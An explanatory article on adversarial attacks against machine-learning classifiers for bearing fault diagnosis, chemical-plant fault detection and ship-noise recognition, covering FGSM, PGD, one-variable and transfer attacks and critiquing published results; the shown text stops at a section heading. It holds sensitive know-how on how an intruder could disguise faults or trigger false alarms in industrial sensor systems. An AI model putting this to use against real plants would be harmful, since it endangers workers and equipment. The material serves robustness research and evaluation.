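# Adversarial attacks on machine fault diagnosis and underwater acoustic classifiers

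## How sensor classifiers work and what an attack on them is

An adversarial attack on a sensor classifier is a deliberate, usually very small change to a sensor's signal that makes a machine-learning model misidentify what produced the signal. The sensors are accelerometers (which measure machine vibration), chemical plant instruments, hydrophones (underwater microphones) and sonar. The models are mostly neural networks, which learn from labelled recordings to tell a healthy bearing from a cracked one, or a tanker from a tug.

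Researchers first found this weakness in image classifiers, where a change too faint for a viewer to notice could turn a correct label into a wrong one, and later found it in speech recognition. *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (Chen and Yan, 2021) applied the idea to vibration signals, and *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (2023) applied it to ship noise. Each paper was presented as the first in its field. The attacker computes the change from a model, which is why it usually does far more harm than random noise of the same size.

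### From a bearing to a diagnosis

A rolling bearing lets a shaft turn inside a stationary machine. Steel balls roll between two grooved rings, an inner race that turns with the shaft and an outer race fixed in the housing. A cage keeps the balls evenly spaced. Under repeated load, fatigue cracks grow in the steel until a flake breaks away and leaves a pit, called a spall. Most kinds of bearing failure produce a spall, according to *A Primer on Vibrational Ball Bearing Feature Generation* (Tom, 2015). Bearings are involved in some 40 to 50 per cent of motor failures, according to IEEE surveys cited in *Hybrid Diagnostic Framework for Interpretable Bearing Fault Classification* (Saouli, Touba and Boudiaf, 2025).

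Each time a ball in a bearing rolls over a spall, the small impact makes the metal between the bearing and the sensor ring briefly at its natural frequency, often several thousand hertz. An accelerometer on the housing converts the ringing into a voltage, which a recorder samples thousands of times a second.

The knocks come at a rate that anyone can calculate from the bearing's dimensions. For a pit in the outer race the formula is

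f_outer = (N / 2) × f_shaft × (1 − (d / D) × cos β)

where N is the number of balls, f_shaft the number of shaft turns per second, d the diameter of a ball, D the pitch diameter (that of the circle through the centres of the balls) and β the contact angle, at which the balls press on the races. The reasoning behind it is short. A ball that rolls without slipping between a still surface and a moving one travels at half the speed of the moving one. The cage therefore turns at a little under half the speed of the shaft, by the factor in the brackets. A pit in the stationary outer race meets all N balls in each turn of the cage, so the knocks come N times as often as the cage turns.

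The bearing in the best-known public dataset, from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) in Ohio, has nine balls and a contact angle of zero. *Application of multi-layer denoising based on ensemble empirical mode decomposition* gives rounded dimensions of 8 mm for the ball and 39 mm for the pitch circle, so the formula yields 4.5 × (1 − 8/39), or 3.58 knocks per turn of the shaft. *Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings with a Spectrum Searching Method* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2015) lists the more exact figure of 3.585. The slowest shaft speed in Case School of Engineering's *Normal Baseline Data* is 1,730 revolutions per minute, or 28.83 per second. At that speed, 3.585 knocks per turn comes to 103.4 knocks per second, or one about every 9.7 milliseconds.

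A pit in the inner race produces a different knock rate because the pit turns with the shaft. *Early Bearing Fault Diagnosis of Rotating Machinery* (2021) explains that each ball passes the pit at the difference between the speeds of the inner race and the cage. For the CWRU bearing, that makes 5.415 knocks per turn of the shaft, or about 156 per second at the same shaft speed. Because the two faults have different rates, an engineer can in principle check a diagnosis by hand.

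In practice the signature is faint. Li and colleagues point out that other vibration usually masks the knock rate at the low end of the spectrum. The signature is clearer at higher frequencies, where it appears as a series of peaks, spaced at the knock rate, around the resonance that the knocks excite. The balls also slip a little, which slightly shifts the timing of each knock and smears the peaks. Much of the older work on bearing diagnosis consists of filters and transforms that extract this pattern.

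A neural network does without most of that craft. Its input has a fixed length, so the recording is first cut into windows of equal size. Chen and Yan used windows of 2,048 samples at 12,000 samples per second. Each window lasts 0.17 seconds and, at the slowest speed, would contain 17 or 18 knocks from an outer-race pit. They then scaled the values to between 0 and 1 and fed them to six networks. One of these, WDCNN, slides a bank of wide filters along the window, then further banks of narrow ones, and outputs a score for each possible bearing condition. The condition with the highest score is the diagnosis. Other designs turn the signal into a picture first. Saouli and colleagues arrange 4,096 samples as a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels and pass it through VGG19, a network pretrained on photographs.

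Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. To do this, the training program repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the network's error. With the weights held fixed, the same calculus can show how a small change in each of the 2,048 input samples would alter the error. Attack methods such as FGSM and PGD start from this second calculation. Training also lets a network use any pattern that separates the classes in the training data, even one that an engineer would regard as an accident of the test rig, rather than the knock rate.

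### From a ship to a vessel class

A passive sonar classifier identifies a vessel from the sound it radiates, without emitting any sound itself. The most useful sounds come from the ship's machinery and propeller. Diesel engines, generators, pumps and gearboxes turn at steady speeds and shake the hull, which sends steady low tones into the water. The propeller adds a hiss across a wide range of frequencies through cavitation, in which the blades lower the water pressure so far that bubbles form and collapse. The hiss swells and fades once per turn of the shaft and, more strongly, once per blade. A four-bladed propeller at 120 revolutions per minute has a shaft rate of 2 hertz and a blade rate of 8 hertz. The tones depend on the engine and its gearing, and the rhythm depends on the propeller and its speed, so together they help distinguish a slow tanker from a small motorboat.

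*QiandaoEar22* (Du and Hong, 2024) describes how one set of such recordings was made. A hydrophone anchored 10 to 15 metres down in a Chinese lake 30 to 50 metres deep, near a shipping channel, recorded 52,734 samples per second to a memory card. Observers on site noted each ship's name and the times it came within about a kilometre and moved away, and these notes became the labels. Many of the recordings contain the sound of several vessels at once, because real channels are busy.

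The classifier usually takes a spectrum computed from the signal rather than the raw waveform. Sonar analysts have long used two kinds, which Du and Hong also tried as inputs. The LOFAR spectrum brings out the steady machinery tones over time, and the DEMON spectrum recovers the slow rhythm of the propeller from the hiss. Neural networks more often receive a mel-spectrogram, which shows the signal's energy by time and frequency, with the frequencies grouped into bands that are narrow at the low end and wide at the high end. The narrow bands preserve detail at low frequencies, where most of the machinery tones lie.

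*Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* uses a typical processing chain. The researchers reduced all recordings to 16,000 samples per second and cut them into five-second segments of 80,000 samples each. A Fourier transform over short overlapping stretches gave the energy at each frequency and moment, and triangular filters grouped the frequencies into 128 bands. The researchers then scaled the resulting grid of 512 time steps by 128 bands and fed it into one of four networks. Two were convolutional networks, which build up from small patches of the grid, and two were Transformers, which relate distant parts of it directly. Each network output a probability for every class of ship.

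### Side-scan sonar

Side-scan sonar is a type of active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and records the echoes. Its two transducers, mounted on a towed body or an underwater vehicle, point to port and starboard. The delay of an echo gives the distance to whatever returned it, and its strength sets the brightness of a pixel. Each pulse produces one line of an image, and the lines build up a picture of the seabed as the sonar moves forward. An object that rises above the seabed appears as a bright patch with a dark acoustic shadow behind it, and both help to identify a mine or a wreck. The strip directly beneath the sonar stays blank and is called the nadir gap. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (Aubard, Madureira and colleagues, 2024) explains that high frequencies show more detail but carry less far, so every survey has to balance range against resolution. Because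 the output is an image, the networks that classify it come more or less directly from computer vision, and attacks on images carry over to it with little change.

### The standard datasets

Most research on attacks uses a few public datasets, and the results make little sense without some idea of what is in them.

The CWRU bearing data come from a test stand with a two-horsepower electric motor. Case School of Engineering's *Apparatus & Procedures* describes how the experimenters used electrical discharge to cut single pits, 0.007 to 0.040 inches in diameter, into the bearings and attached accelerometers to the motor housing with magnets. They ran the motor at loads of 0 to 3 horsepower, with shaft speeds from 1,797 down to 1,730 revolutions per minute. Studies of classifiers usually keep three pit sizes (0.007, 0.014 and 0.021 inches) and three positions (inner race, ball and outer race),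 which give nine fault classes and, with the healthy bearing, ten classes in all. Chen and Yan cut 1,000 windows for each class and used 60 per cent for training, 20 per cent for validation and 20 per cent for testing. All six of their networks classified more than 99 per cent of the test windows correctly, so the task is easy without an attack. The faults are artificial, and all the windows come from one small rig.

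The Tennessee Eastman process is a computer simulation of a chemical plant. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2024) uses an enlarged version with 28 types of fault and 100 simulated runs of each. Each run passes smoothly from normal operation into the fault and records 52 sensor values at each of 2,000 time steps. The classifier receives a sliding window of the most recent steps from all 52 channels and labels it as normal operation or as a specific fault. Unlike a vibration window, which contains a single fast oscillation, this window contains 52 mostly slow signals linked by the chemistry and by the plant's control loops.

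The two usual datasets for ships are ShipsEar and DeepShip. ShipsEar has 90 recordings of eleven types of vessel and some natural background noise, made off the coast of north-west Spain. Researchers generally merge these into five classes, four of vessels and one of background. DeepShip is much larger, with about 47 hours of sound from 265 ships in four classes: cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs. It is also harder to classify. Without any attack, the four networks in the 2023 study all exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on ShipsEar, against 78 per cent on DeepShip. Du and Hong remark that most recordings in both datasets contain a single ship in simple surroundings.

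Side-scan sonar has no equivalent. Aubard and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of openly available sonar images, which leaves many groups training and testing on their own private data.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Write x for an input, such as a window of vibration or a spectrogram, and f for the classifier. An adversarial example is a second input, x′ = x + δ, for which f gives a wrong answer although it answered x correctly, and although the machine or ship behind the signal has not changed. The added part, δ, is the perturbation. Some limit on δ is necessary, or the definition would cover any recording of something else. The usual limit is the perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed at any single point:

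|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every point i of the input

An attack of this kind changes the inputs to a trained model but not the model itself. Pozdnyakov and colleagues call it evasion and distinguish it from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data.

The budget ε is measured in the units of the model's input after scaling, so two studies with the same ε may have allowed quite different attacks. Pozdnyakov and colleagues standardised the Tennessee Eastman data, subtracting each sensor's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A budget of 0.03 then allows each channel to change by up to 3 per cent of its standard deviation. For a thermometer whose readings have a standard deviation of half a degree, that is 0.015 of a degree. Chen and Yan scaled their data from 0 to 1, so the same budget allows a change of up to 3 per cent of the whole range, which may be a large fraction of the ordinary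 vibration.

Attacks on photographs keep the perturbation small because a person might notice a larger one. Chen and Yan argue that this reason does not fit vibration, since nobody can hear a bearing's condition in the signal anyway. They prefer to measure the perturbation by the energy an attacker has to supply. For both machines and ships, another reason to keep it small is that a large disturbance may trip a simple alarm on the signal's overall level, even if nobody is listening.

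### How large is a perturbation?

The budget caps the change at each point. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) gives the size of the whole perturbation relative to the whole signal:

SNR = 10 log₁₀ (signal energy / perturbation energy)

Energy here is the sum of squared values over the window, and the result is in decibels. A lower figure means a larger perturbation.

A standardised signal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so its average squared value is 1. A perturbation that changes every point by the full budget of ε = 0.03, upwards at some points and downwards at others, has an average squared value of 0.03² = 0.0009. The SNR is therefore 10 log₁₀(1/0.0009), or about 30 decibels. The perturbation has 3 per cent of the signal's typical amplitude and less than a thousandth of its energy. On the same signal, a budget of 0.01 gives 40 decibels and one of 0.1 gives 20, and each doubling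 of the budget lowers the SNR by about 6 decibels.

These figures hold only for standardised signals. Suppose a vibration window is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with a mean of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.12. If every point is perturbed by 0.03, the signal-to-noise ratio is 12 decibels when only the energy of the vibration is counted. It is nearly 25 decibels when the constant 0.5 is also counted, though that constant carries no information about the bearing. Papers do not always state which calculation they used.

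Chen and Yan's "cost" is the same logarithm without the factor of ten, averaged over segments of the signal, so a cost of 1.72 corresponds to 17.2 decibels. A higher cost means a fainter perturbation. The 2023 ship study compared the original and altered mel-spectrograms, so its SNR describes values in a scaled picture, not the loudness of an interfering sound in the water.

### The attacker's aim, access and knowledge

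An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. In fault diagnosis, Chen and Yan take the attacker's aim to be turning "normal" into "faulty" or the reverse. A false fault may stop a production line for an inspection that finds nothing, whereas a false "normal" leaves a failing bearing in service. An untargeted attack on a ten-class bearing model may do neither. For example, it may only change the reported pit size from 0.014 to 0.021 inches, and a maintenance crew would replace the bearing in either case. A high success rate for untargeted attacks therefore does not by itself show that an attacker could hide a fault.

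What the attacker can reach matters at least as much. There are four main places to interfere:

- **Stored data.** The attacker can write to the files or database from which the model takes its input. Every sample is open to change, by an exact amount, and there is no hurry.
- **The network link.** The attacker sits between the sensor and the computer and alters the readings on their way. The control is nearly as fine, but the change has to be ready in time.
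- **The sensor.** The attacker is next to the machine or the hydrophone and presses a vibrating device against the mounting, say, or feeds a signal into the cable. The false signal adds to the true one, which the attacker cannot remove.
- **The surroundings.** The attacker plays a sound into the water, or shakes the machine somewhere else. Metal or water then carries the disturbance to the sensor and changes it on the way.

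A digital attack interferes with files or network traffic, while a physical attack interferes with the sensor or its surroundings. Readers cannot always tell from a paper's title or abstract which kind it covers. The 2023 ship study, for example, added its perturbations to the mel-spectrogram, which exists only in the memory of the computer that runs the classifier. An attacker with an underwater loudspeaker would have to find a sound that produces the desired spectrogram after passing through the hydrophone, sampling and filters, and such a sound may not exist.

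An intruder who can rewrite a file of sensor readings could simply replace it with an old recording of a healthy machine. A small, carefully computed perturbation is therefore useful mainly where something besides the classifier checks the data, such as an alarm on the vibration level or an operator who compares the readings with those of neighbouring instruments.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's structure and weights and can calculate directly how each point of the input affects the error. Pozdnyakov and colleagues extend the definition so that the attacker also knows any defence in place and can attack it. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has only some of this information, such as the type of network but not its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most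 submit a limited number of inputs and observe the answers. A black-box attacker often trains a surrogate model, computes a perturbation on it and tries that perturbation on the target. This is called a transfer attack.

Chen and Yan assume that the attacker has full knowledge, though they concede that this is impractical in most situations. The assumption is defensible for a first test, because a model that withstands an attacker with every advantage is at little risk from one with fewer. If the model fails, however, the test shows only that a harmful perturbation exists. Separate evidence is needed to show whether a less informed attacker could find that perturbation or get it to the sensor.

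## Attacks on fault diagnosis models with full access to the model

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how changing each point of the signal would affect the model's error. The two standard white-box attacks, FGSM and PGD, differ mainly in how many times they do this calculation.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Training reduces a number called the loss, J, which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. An untargeted attacker wants J to be large for one particular window x with its true label y, and leaves the weights alone. The useful quantity is the slope gᵢ, the rate at which the loss rises as sample i increases. One backward pass through the network yields the slopes for all the samples at once; together they form the gradient. For a small perturbation δ, the loss becomes approximately

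J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the largest possible sum while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and +ε. Each term contains only its own δᵢ, so the attacker can settle the samples one at a time. Where the slope is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε:

δᵢ = ε × sign(gᵢ)

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed for images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every sample in the signal by the full budget, even where the slope is nearly zero. The budget limits each sample separately, so moving one sample less would not allow another to move more. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the slopes of the loss for the wanted label and steps in the opposite direction, which makes that label more probable.

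### Why small changes add up

A simplified model shows why choosing the sign of each change makes the method powerful. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of 2,048 samples, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attack moves each sample up or down by ε = 0.01. If each change has the same sign as its weight, it adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, and the total shift is 2,048 × 0.0001, or about 0.20. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.0001 × √2,048, or about 0.0045.

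The aligned perturbation therefore moves the score √2,048, or about 45, times as far as random noise of the same size. Noise would need about 45 times the amplitude, or 33 decibels more energy, to have the same effect.

Whether a shift of 0.20 changes the diagnosis depends on how far apart the classes are. A standardised signal unrelated to the weights typically scores about 0.45 above or below zero, so a 1 per cent change in amplitude moves the score by nearly half its usual spread. A signal that matched the weights perfectly would score about 20, and the same change would hardly matter.

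Goodfellow and colleagues generalised from this kind of sum. With weights of average size m, an aligned perturbation shifts the score by ε × m × n, so the shift should grow in proportion to the input length n. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrected this argument. Designers give layers with more inputs smaller starting weights, in proportion to 1/√n, to keep the output at a steady size, so the shift grows only as √n. In the example above, a window of 512 samples would have weights of 0.02 and an aligned shift of 0.10. Because the shift grows as √n, a window four times as long would be twice as vulnerable.

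Their proof covers networks at the start of training. To test whether the result held after training, they enlarged small photographs from 32 to 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a network of the same capacity at each size. Vulnerability still rose with the square root of the input length, except under strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps the slopes small. By then, accuracy on clean images had begun to fall.

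The result can be applied to vibration signals with some caution. Copying pixels adds inputs but no information, which is closer to sampling a bearing's vibration faster than necessary than to recording it for longer. A longer recording contains more knocks, which provide more evidence for the right answer.

Researchers also disagree about how literally to take the weighted sum. Many networks are made of many flat pieces joined at bends, and the sum is exact within one piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the pieces between ordinary images and their FGSM versions. An image and its FGSM version did not lie on the same piece, and the path between them crossed more bends than a path in a random direction, which contradicts the strict form of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues nevertheless found that the average size of the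 slopes predicted vulnerability almost perfectly in the networks they trained. Both findings can hold if the bends are numerous but mostly slight. Even so, a slope measured at the start of a step may no longer be accurate at the end.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

PGD deals with this by taking smaller steps and measuring the slopes again after each one. With α for the size of a step, the update is

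x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α × sign(g⁽ᵗ⁾) )

where g⁽ᵗ⁾ holds the slopes at the current, already altered signal. The symbol Π stands for projection: any sample that has strayed more than ε from its original value goes back to the edge of the budget. Take a sample with an original value of 0.50, a budget of 0.03 and steps of 0.01. Three upward steps bring it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, and projection returns it to 0.53. If the slope at that sample then changes sign, the next step lowers it to 0.52, whereas FGSM would have left it at 0.53 for good.

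PGD can arrive at different perturbations depending on where it starts, so attackers often run it several times from random points inside the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five examples from two standard image collections. The final perturbations lay far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. They conceded that isolated, more harmful perturbations might exist that gradient-based attacks would not find, and their evidence comes from images. PGD nevertheless became the usual test of a classifier's resistance because of these findings, and later studies of machines adopted it.

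### Six bearing networks

Chen and Yan ran both attacks on their six networks, all of which were almost perfectly accurate on the clean CWRU windows. The table gives the average attack success rate. The decibel figures are their cost measure multiplied by ten.

| Network | Untargeted FGSM | Untargeted PGD | Targeted FGSM | Targeted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDCNN | 97.50% (17.2 dB) | 99.90% (7.3 dB) | 15.85% | 29.55% |
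| LeNet | 79.95% (17.2 dB) | 99.95% (6.6 dB) | 0.05% | 9.95% |
| Residual network | 92.25% (17.2 dB) | 95.20% (6.1 dB) | 20.30% | 31.25% |
| AlexNet | 65.80% (15.5 dB) | 96.40% (8.3 dB) | 12.75% | 96.50% |
| One-dimensional CNN | 85.55% (17.2 dB) | 94.25% (6.9 dB) | 19.45% | 0% |
| BiLSTM | 81.45% (19.3 dB) | 92.15% (8.8 dB) | 1.35% | 5.45% |

Untargeted attacks worked on all six networks. A single FGSM step fooled them on between two thirds and nearly all of the windows, and PGD fooled them on at least 92 per cent. PGD's success rate varied little with network design, although the designs range from simple convolutional networks to the BiLSTM, which reads the signal in sequence.

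Targeted attacks mostly failed. PGD produced the attacker's chosen class in 0 to 31 per cent of cases for five of the networks and in 96.5 per cent for AlexNet. Chen and Yan traced the difference to a normalisation step that AlexNet lacked, and based a defence on that step.

The low success rates are weaker evidence of resistance than they look. Against the one-dimensional CNN, targeted PGD never succeeded, while single-step FGSM succeeded in 19 per cent of cases. PGD can take many steps, so it should do at least as well as FGSM unless its settings are poor or the gradients are misleading. PGD's zero success rate probably reflects a badly tuned attack, and some of the other targeted rates may be too low for the same reason.

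The wrong answers were concentrated in four of the ten classes: 0.014-inch and 0.021-inch pits in the ball, and 0.021-inch pits in the inner and outer races. Chen and Yan attribute this to some conditions resembling one another more closely than others after the signals are scaled. In their plots, the healthy bearing is easy to tell from some of the faulty ones, so they consider it reasonable that an attack seldom turns "faulty" into "normal" but readily turns one fault into another.

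Hiding a fault, the most dangerous error for a maintenance crew, thus appears to be the hardest one to produce.

### How small were the perturbations?

Chen and Yan describe their perturbations as small, even imperceptible, and conclude that attacks can succeed "without being discovered". Their measurements do not support this for PGD. Against WDCNN, the signal-to-perturbation ratio was about 17 decibels for FGSM and about 7 for PGD. The PGD perturbation therefore had nearly ten times the energy of the FGSM perturbation, and its typical amplitude was 43 per cent of the signal's, compared with 14 per cent for FGSM.

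The cause is probably the way the paper limits PGD. Its formula clips the altered signal to the range from 0 to 1 but does not project it back to a budget around the original, so the perturbation can keep growing with each step. The paper also gives no value for ε, the step size or the number of steps. PGD's higher success rates in the table may therefore come from the perturbation's extra energy, from recomputing the gradient at each step, or from both, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

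Even the figures of 17 and 7 decibels make the perturbations look smaller relative to the signal than they are, because Chen and Yan's formula squares the scaled samples without first subtracting the mean, which counts the constant offset as signal energy. If a window again has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.12, removing the offset lowers every figure by 12.6 decibels.

On that assumption, FGSM against WDCNN worked at about 4.6 decibels, with an implied budget of 0.07, well over half the vibration's standard deviation. PGD worked at about −5.3 decibels, so the perturbation had more than three times the energy of the vibration. If the standard deviation were 0.15 instead, the figures would be 6.4 and −3.5 decibels, which changes little.

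If the perturbations are unrelated to the vibration, a simple alarm on the overall vibration level would register a rise of about 16 per cent under FGSM, which might pass for a change of load, and a rough doubling under PGD. Chen and Yan showed that six accurate networks give wrong diagnoses when an attacker adds a calculated perturbation of moderate to large size, but they did not show that a faint one is enough.

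A later study on the same bearing data comes closer to doing so. *SCS-JPGD* (2025) trained a three-layer convolutional network on four classes (normal, ball, inner race and outer race) and scaled the signals to between 0 and 1. Its attack is PGD with a proper projection onto the budget. The abstract speaks of misleading "black-box models", but each step uses the gradient of the network under attack, so the attack is white-box. The researchers treated each of the four shaft speeds as a separate case:

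| Shaft speed (rpm) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,730 | 79.34% | 4.43% |
| 1,750 | 70.07% | 8.06% |
| 1,772 | 77.47% | 39.80% |
| 1,797 | 91.39% | 1.84% |

Guessing among four classes would be right about 25 per cent of the time, so at three of the speeds the attack made the network much less accurate than guessing. The classes distinguish only the damaged part, not the size of the pit, so in every error the network identified the wrong part, reported a fault that didn't exist or missed a real one.

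The study recommends a budget of 0.009. With the standard deviation of 0.12 assumed above, the signal, excluding its offset, would be about 22 decibels above the perturbation, which is far smaller than either of Chen and Yan's. In a separate test at 1,797 revolutions per minute, a budget of 0.05 brought accuracy on attacked windows close to zero. However, the networks misclassified between 9 and 30 per cent of the clean windows, on a task with fewer classes than Chen and Yan's networks had handled almost without error. Poorly trained networks may be easier to mislead, so the figures are best read as an upper estimate of the effect of such small perturbations on bearing diagnosis.

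### Changing a single process sensor

In a chemical plant, the classifier's input comes from separate instruments, and an intruder may control only one of them. *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* (Zhuo, Shardt and Ge, 2022) examines how much damage that intruder could do. The attack alters one variable at a time within a set limit and stops when the classifier's answer changes. It uses the classifier's outputs but not its gradients, so strictly it is a black-box attack. The objection in *Black box adversarial examples via frequency distortion against fault diagnosis systems* (2025) that earlier evaluations assumed an unrealistic degree of access therefore does not apply to it. This section covers it with FGSM and PGD because Zhuo and colleagues compared all three on the same neural network, and because the gradients help to explain its success.

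They used the Tennessee Eastman simulation, which covers normal operation and 21 faults, and a dataset of surface defects on steel plates, with 1,941 samples, 27 measured attributes and seven types of defect. They trained a neural network and two older kinds of classifier, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour method, on each dataset. They attacked only the samples that a classifier had labelled correctly, and measured the change as a percentage of the altered variable's value after scaling to between 0 and 1.

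On the Tennessee Eastman data, a change of up to 10 per cent in one variable fooled the neural network on 36.5 per cent of samples, and a change of up to 20 per cent fooled it on 62.6 per cent. The older classifiers were somewhat harder to fool. All three models were harder to fool on the steel plates data, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to their higher accuracy on unaltered samples.

Accuracy on clean samples was modest throughout. The neural network correctly classified 75.8 per cent of Tennessee Eastman samples and 78.4 per cent of steel plates. Many samples must have been close to a boundary between two faults, where a small perturbation can change the diagnosis.

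Zhuo and colleagues gave all the attacks the same Euclidean distance from the original sample. Altering one variable then worked about as well as altering all of them with PGD, a gradient attack, on the Tennessee Eastman data, and better on the steel plates data.

This may be because FGSM spreads its changes over all the variables. If an attacker spreads a fixed distance evenly over n variables, the effect on the loss is proportional to √n times the average slope. If the whole distance goes into one variable, the effect is proportional to that variable's slope. Changing one variable therefore has more effect when its slope is more than √n times the average, which is about seven times for the 50 or so process variables and about five times for the 27 steel attributes. For a vibration window of 2,048 samples, the ratio would have to exceed 45, and no single sample is likely to matter that much.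 The one-variable attack can also try large changes directly, whereas a gradient attack follows the local slope, which may lead in the wrong direction.

In the process data, variables 17 and 48 were the easiest to exploit, and the loss was much steeper along them than along the others. Variables 3 and 26 were among the most resistant. In a plot for samples of fault 5, the slope along variable 48 was about ten times the slope along variable 2. A plant can use its classifier's steepest variables to decide which instruments to protect first, though a newly trained classifier may have different ones.

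The faults also varied in how easily they could be disguised. Fault 7, which the network recognised with high confidence, was the hardest to disguise. Faults 15, 16 and 21 were the easiest, and were also the ones the network classified poorly without any attack. Some disguises worked in only one direction. The network readily misclassified altered samples of fault 21 as fault 20, but seldom the reverse. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the regions that the network assigns to each fault. Samples of fault 21 lie in a narrow region bordering fault 20's, whereas samples of fault 20 cluster away from that border in their own, wider region.

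Fault 4 is the most extreme example of this geometry. It was hard to make the model mistake it for almost any other fault, but 68.55 per cent of the successful attacks on it made the model predict fault 11. On average, changing any one of nearly 31 variables was enough to cause that error. On the plots, fault 11's region surrounds fault 4's on nearly every side. As with the bearings, in most of the errors that Zhuo and colleagues examined, the model mistook one fault for another.

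An attack can also raise a false alarm. Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues present *AADMIP*, a software system for testing attacks and defences on process data. In one example, a classifier labels a window of normal Tennessee Eastman operation as fault 16 after a bounded perturbation. A plot of one affected sensor shows the altered readings close to the originals. In their larger benchmark on the same process, which tested six attacks on three networks, the models were also highly vulnerable.

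## Attacks without access to the target model

An intruder in a factory will rarely have the model weights that FGSM and PGD need. In *Evaluating practical adversarial robustness of fault diagnosis systems via spectrogram-aware ensemble method*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe a setup they consider typical. Sensors send their signals to a small embedded device near the machine, which forwards them to a server that runs the fault diagnosis model. Operators guard the server closely because it may also control equipment or hold confidential files. The embedded device is easier to attack, and someone who breaks into it can alter every reading before it reaches the model, without access to the model itself.

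This account is plausible, but the researchers offer no survey of real plants to support it. It does not hold when the model runs on the embedded device, since an intruder there could copy the weights and mount a white-box attack.

### Training a surrogate

When the target model is on a protected server, an attacker can use a transfer attack, which requires labelled recordings to train a surrogate model. The attack works to the extent that the gradients of the surrogate's loss point in the same direction as the target's, which is more likely when both networks were trained on similar data. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of image classifiers, describes a strict form in which the attacker sends no queries to the target while computing the perturbation.

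Kim and colleagues assume that the attacker has a public dataset on which to train a copy of the target. An eavesdropper could also record readings from the plant's own network. If the target returns its diagnoses to whoever submits the data, the attacker can use them as labels. An early demonstration by Papernot and colleagues, described in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025), used only the target's predicted labels, and over 84 per cent of the adversarial examples misled the target. One attack in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark by Pozdnyakov and colleagues also uses such a copy. An intruder on an embedded device may not be able to get labels from the target, because the diagnosis goes to the maintenance engineers and not back to the device.

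### Hand-made features and older classifiers

*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities* (Habibollahi Najaf Abadi, 2021) tested a transfer attack on older types of bearing classifiers. Condition-based maintenance means repairing a machine when measurements show that it needs repair. The study split CWRU recordings into 0.1-second windows and reduced each window to twelve numbers, such as the peak, the root mean square and the frequency of the strongest tone. The four classes were normal, ball fault, inner race fault and outer race fault.

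Habibollahi Najaf Abadi trained the surrogate, a small neural network with hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, on 40 per cent of the data, ran FGSM on it to alter a further 20 per cent, and used the remaining 40 per cent to train the targets. The attacker knew the twelve features but not the type of classifier, so this is a grey-box attack. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number, with a maximum of 1.

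| Target classifier | F1, clean data | F1, attacked at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Decision tree | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Support vector machine (curved boundary) | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.96 | 0.52 |

Among the target models, quadratic discriminant analysis, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class, did worst. The k-nearest-neighbours method, which gives a window the label of the most similar training windows, lost no accuracy. This is probably because changing each of twelve features by 0.05 moves a point by only 0.17 (0.05 × √12), too little to give it neighbours from another class if the classes are well separated.

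The errors were mostly of the less dangerous kind. At ε = 0.03, the random forest classified 498 of 658 healthy windows as ball faults, which would lead to needless inspections, but only 3 of 3,693 faulty windows as normal. The decision tree classified one faulty window as normal and the perceptron four, and neither misclassified any healthy windows.

The attack changed the twelve features but not the vibration signal. The features depend on one another. For example, the square of the root mean square equals the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation. FGSM changes each feature separately without preserving these relationships, so some of the altered sets may not match any possible vibration. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi assumes that the intruder injects the features at the decision stage, which is on the protected server in the arrangement Kim and colleagues describe.

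### Imitating the spectrum of another state

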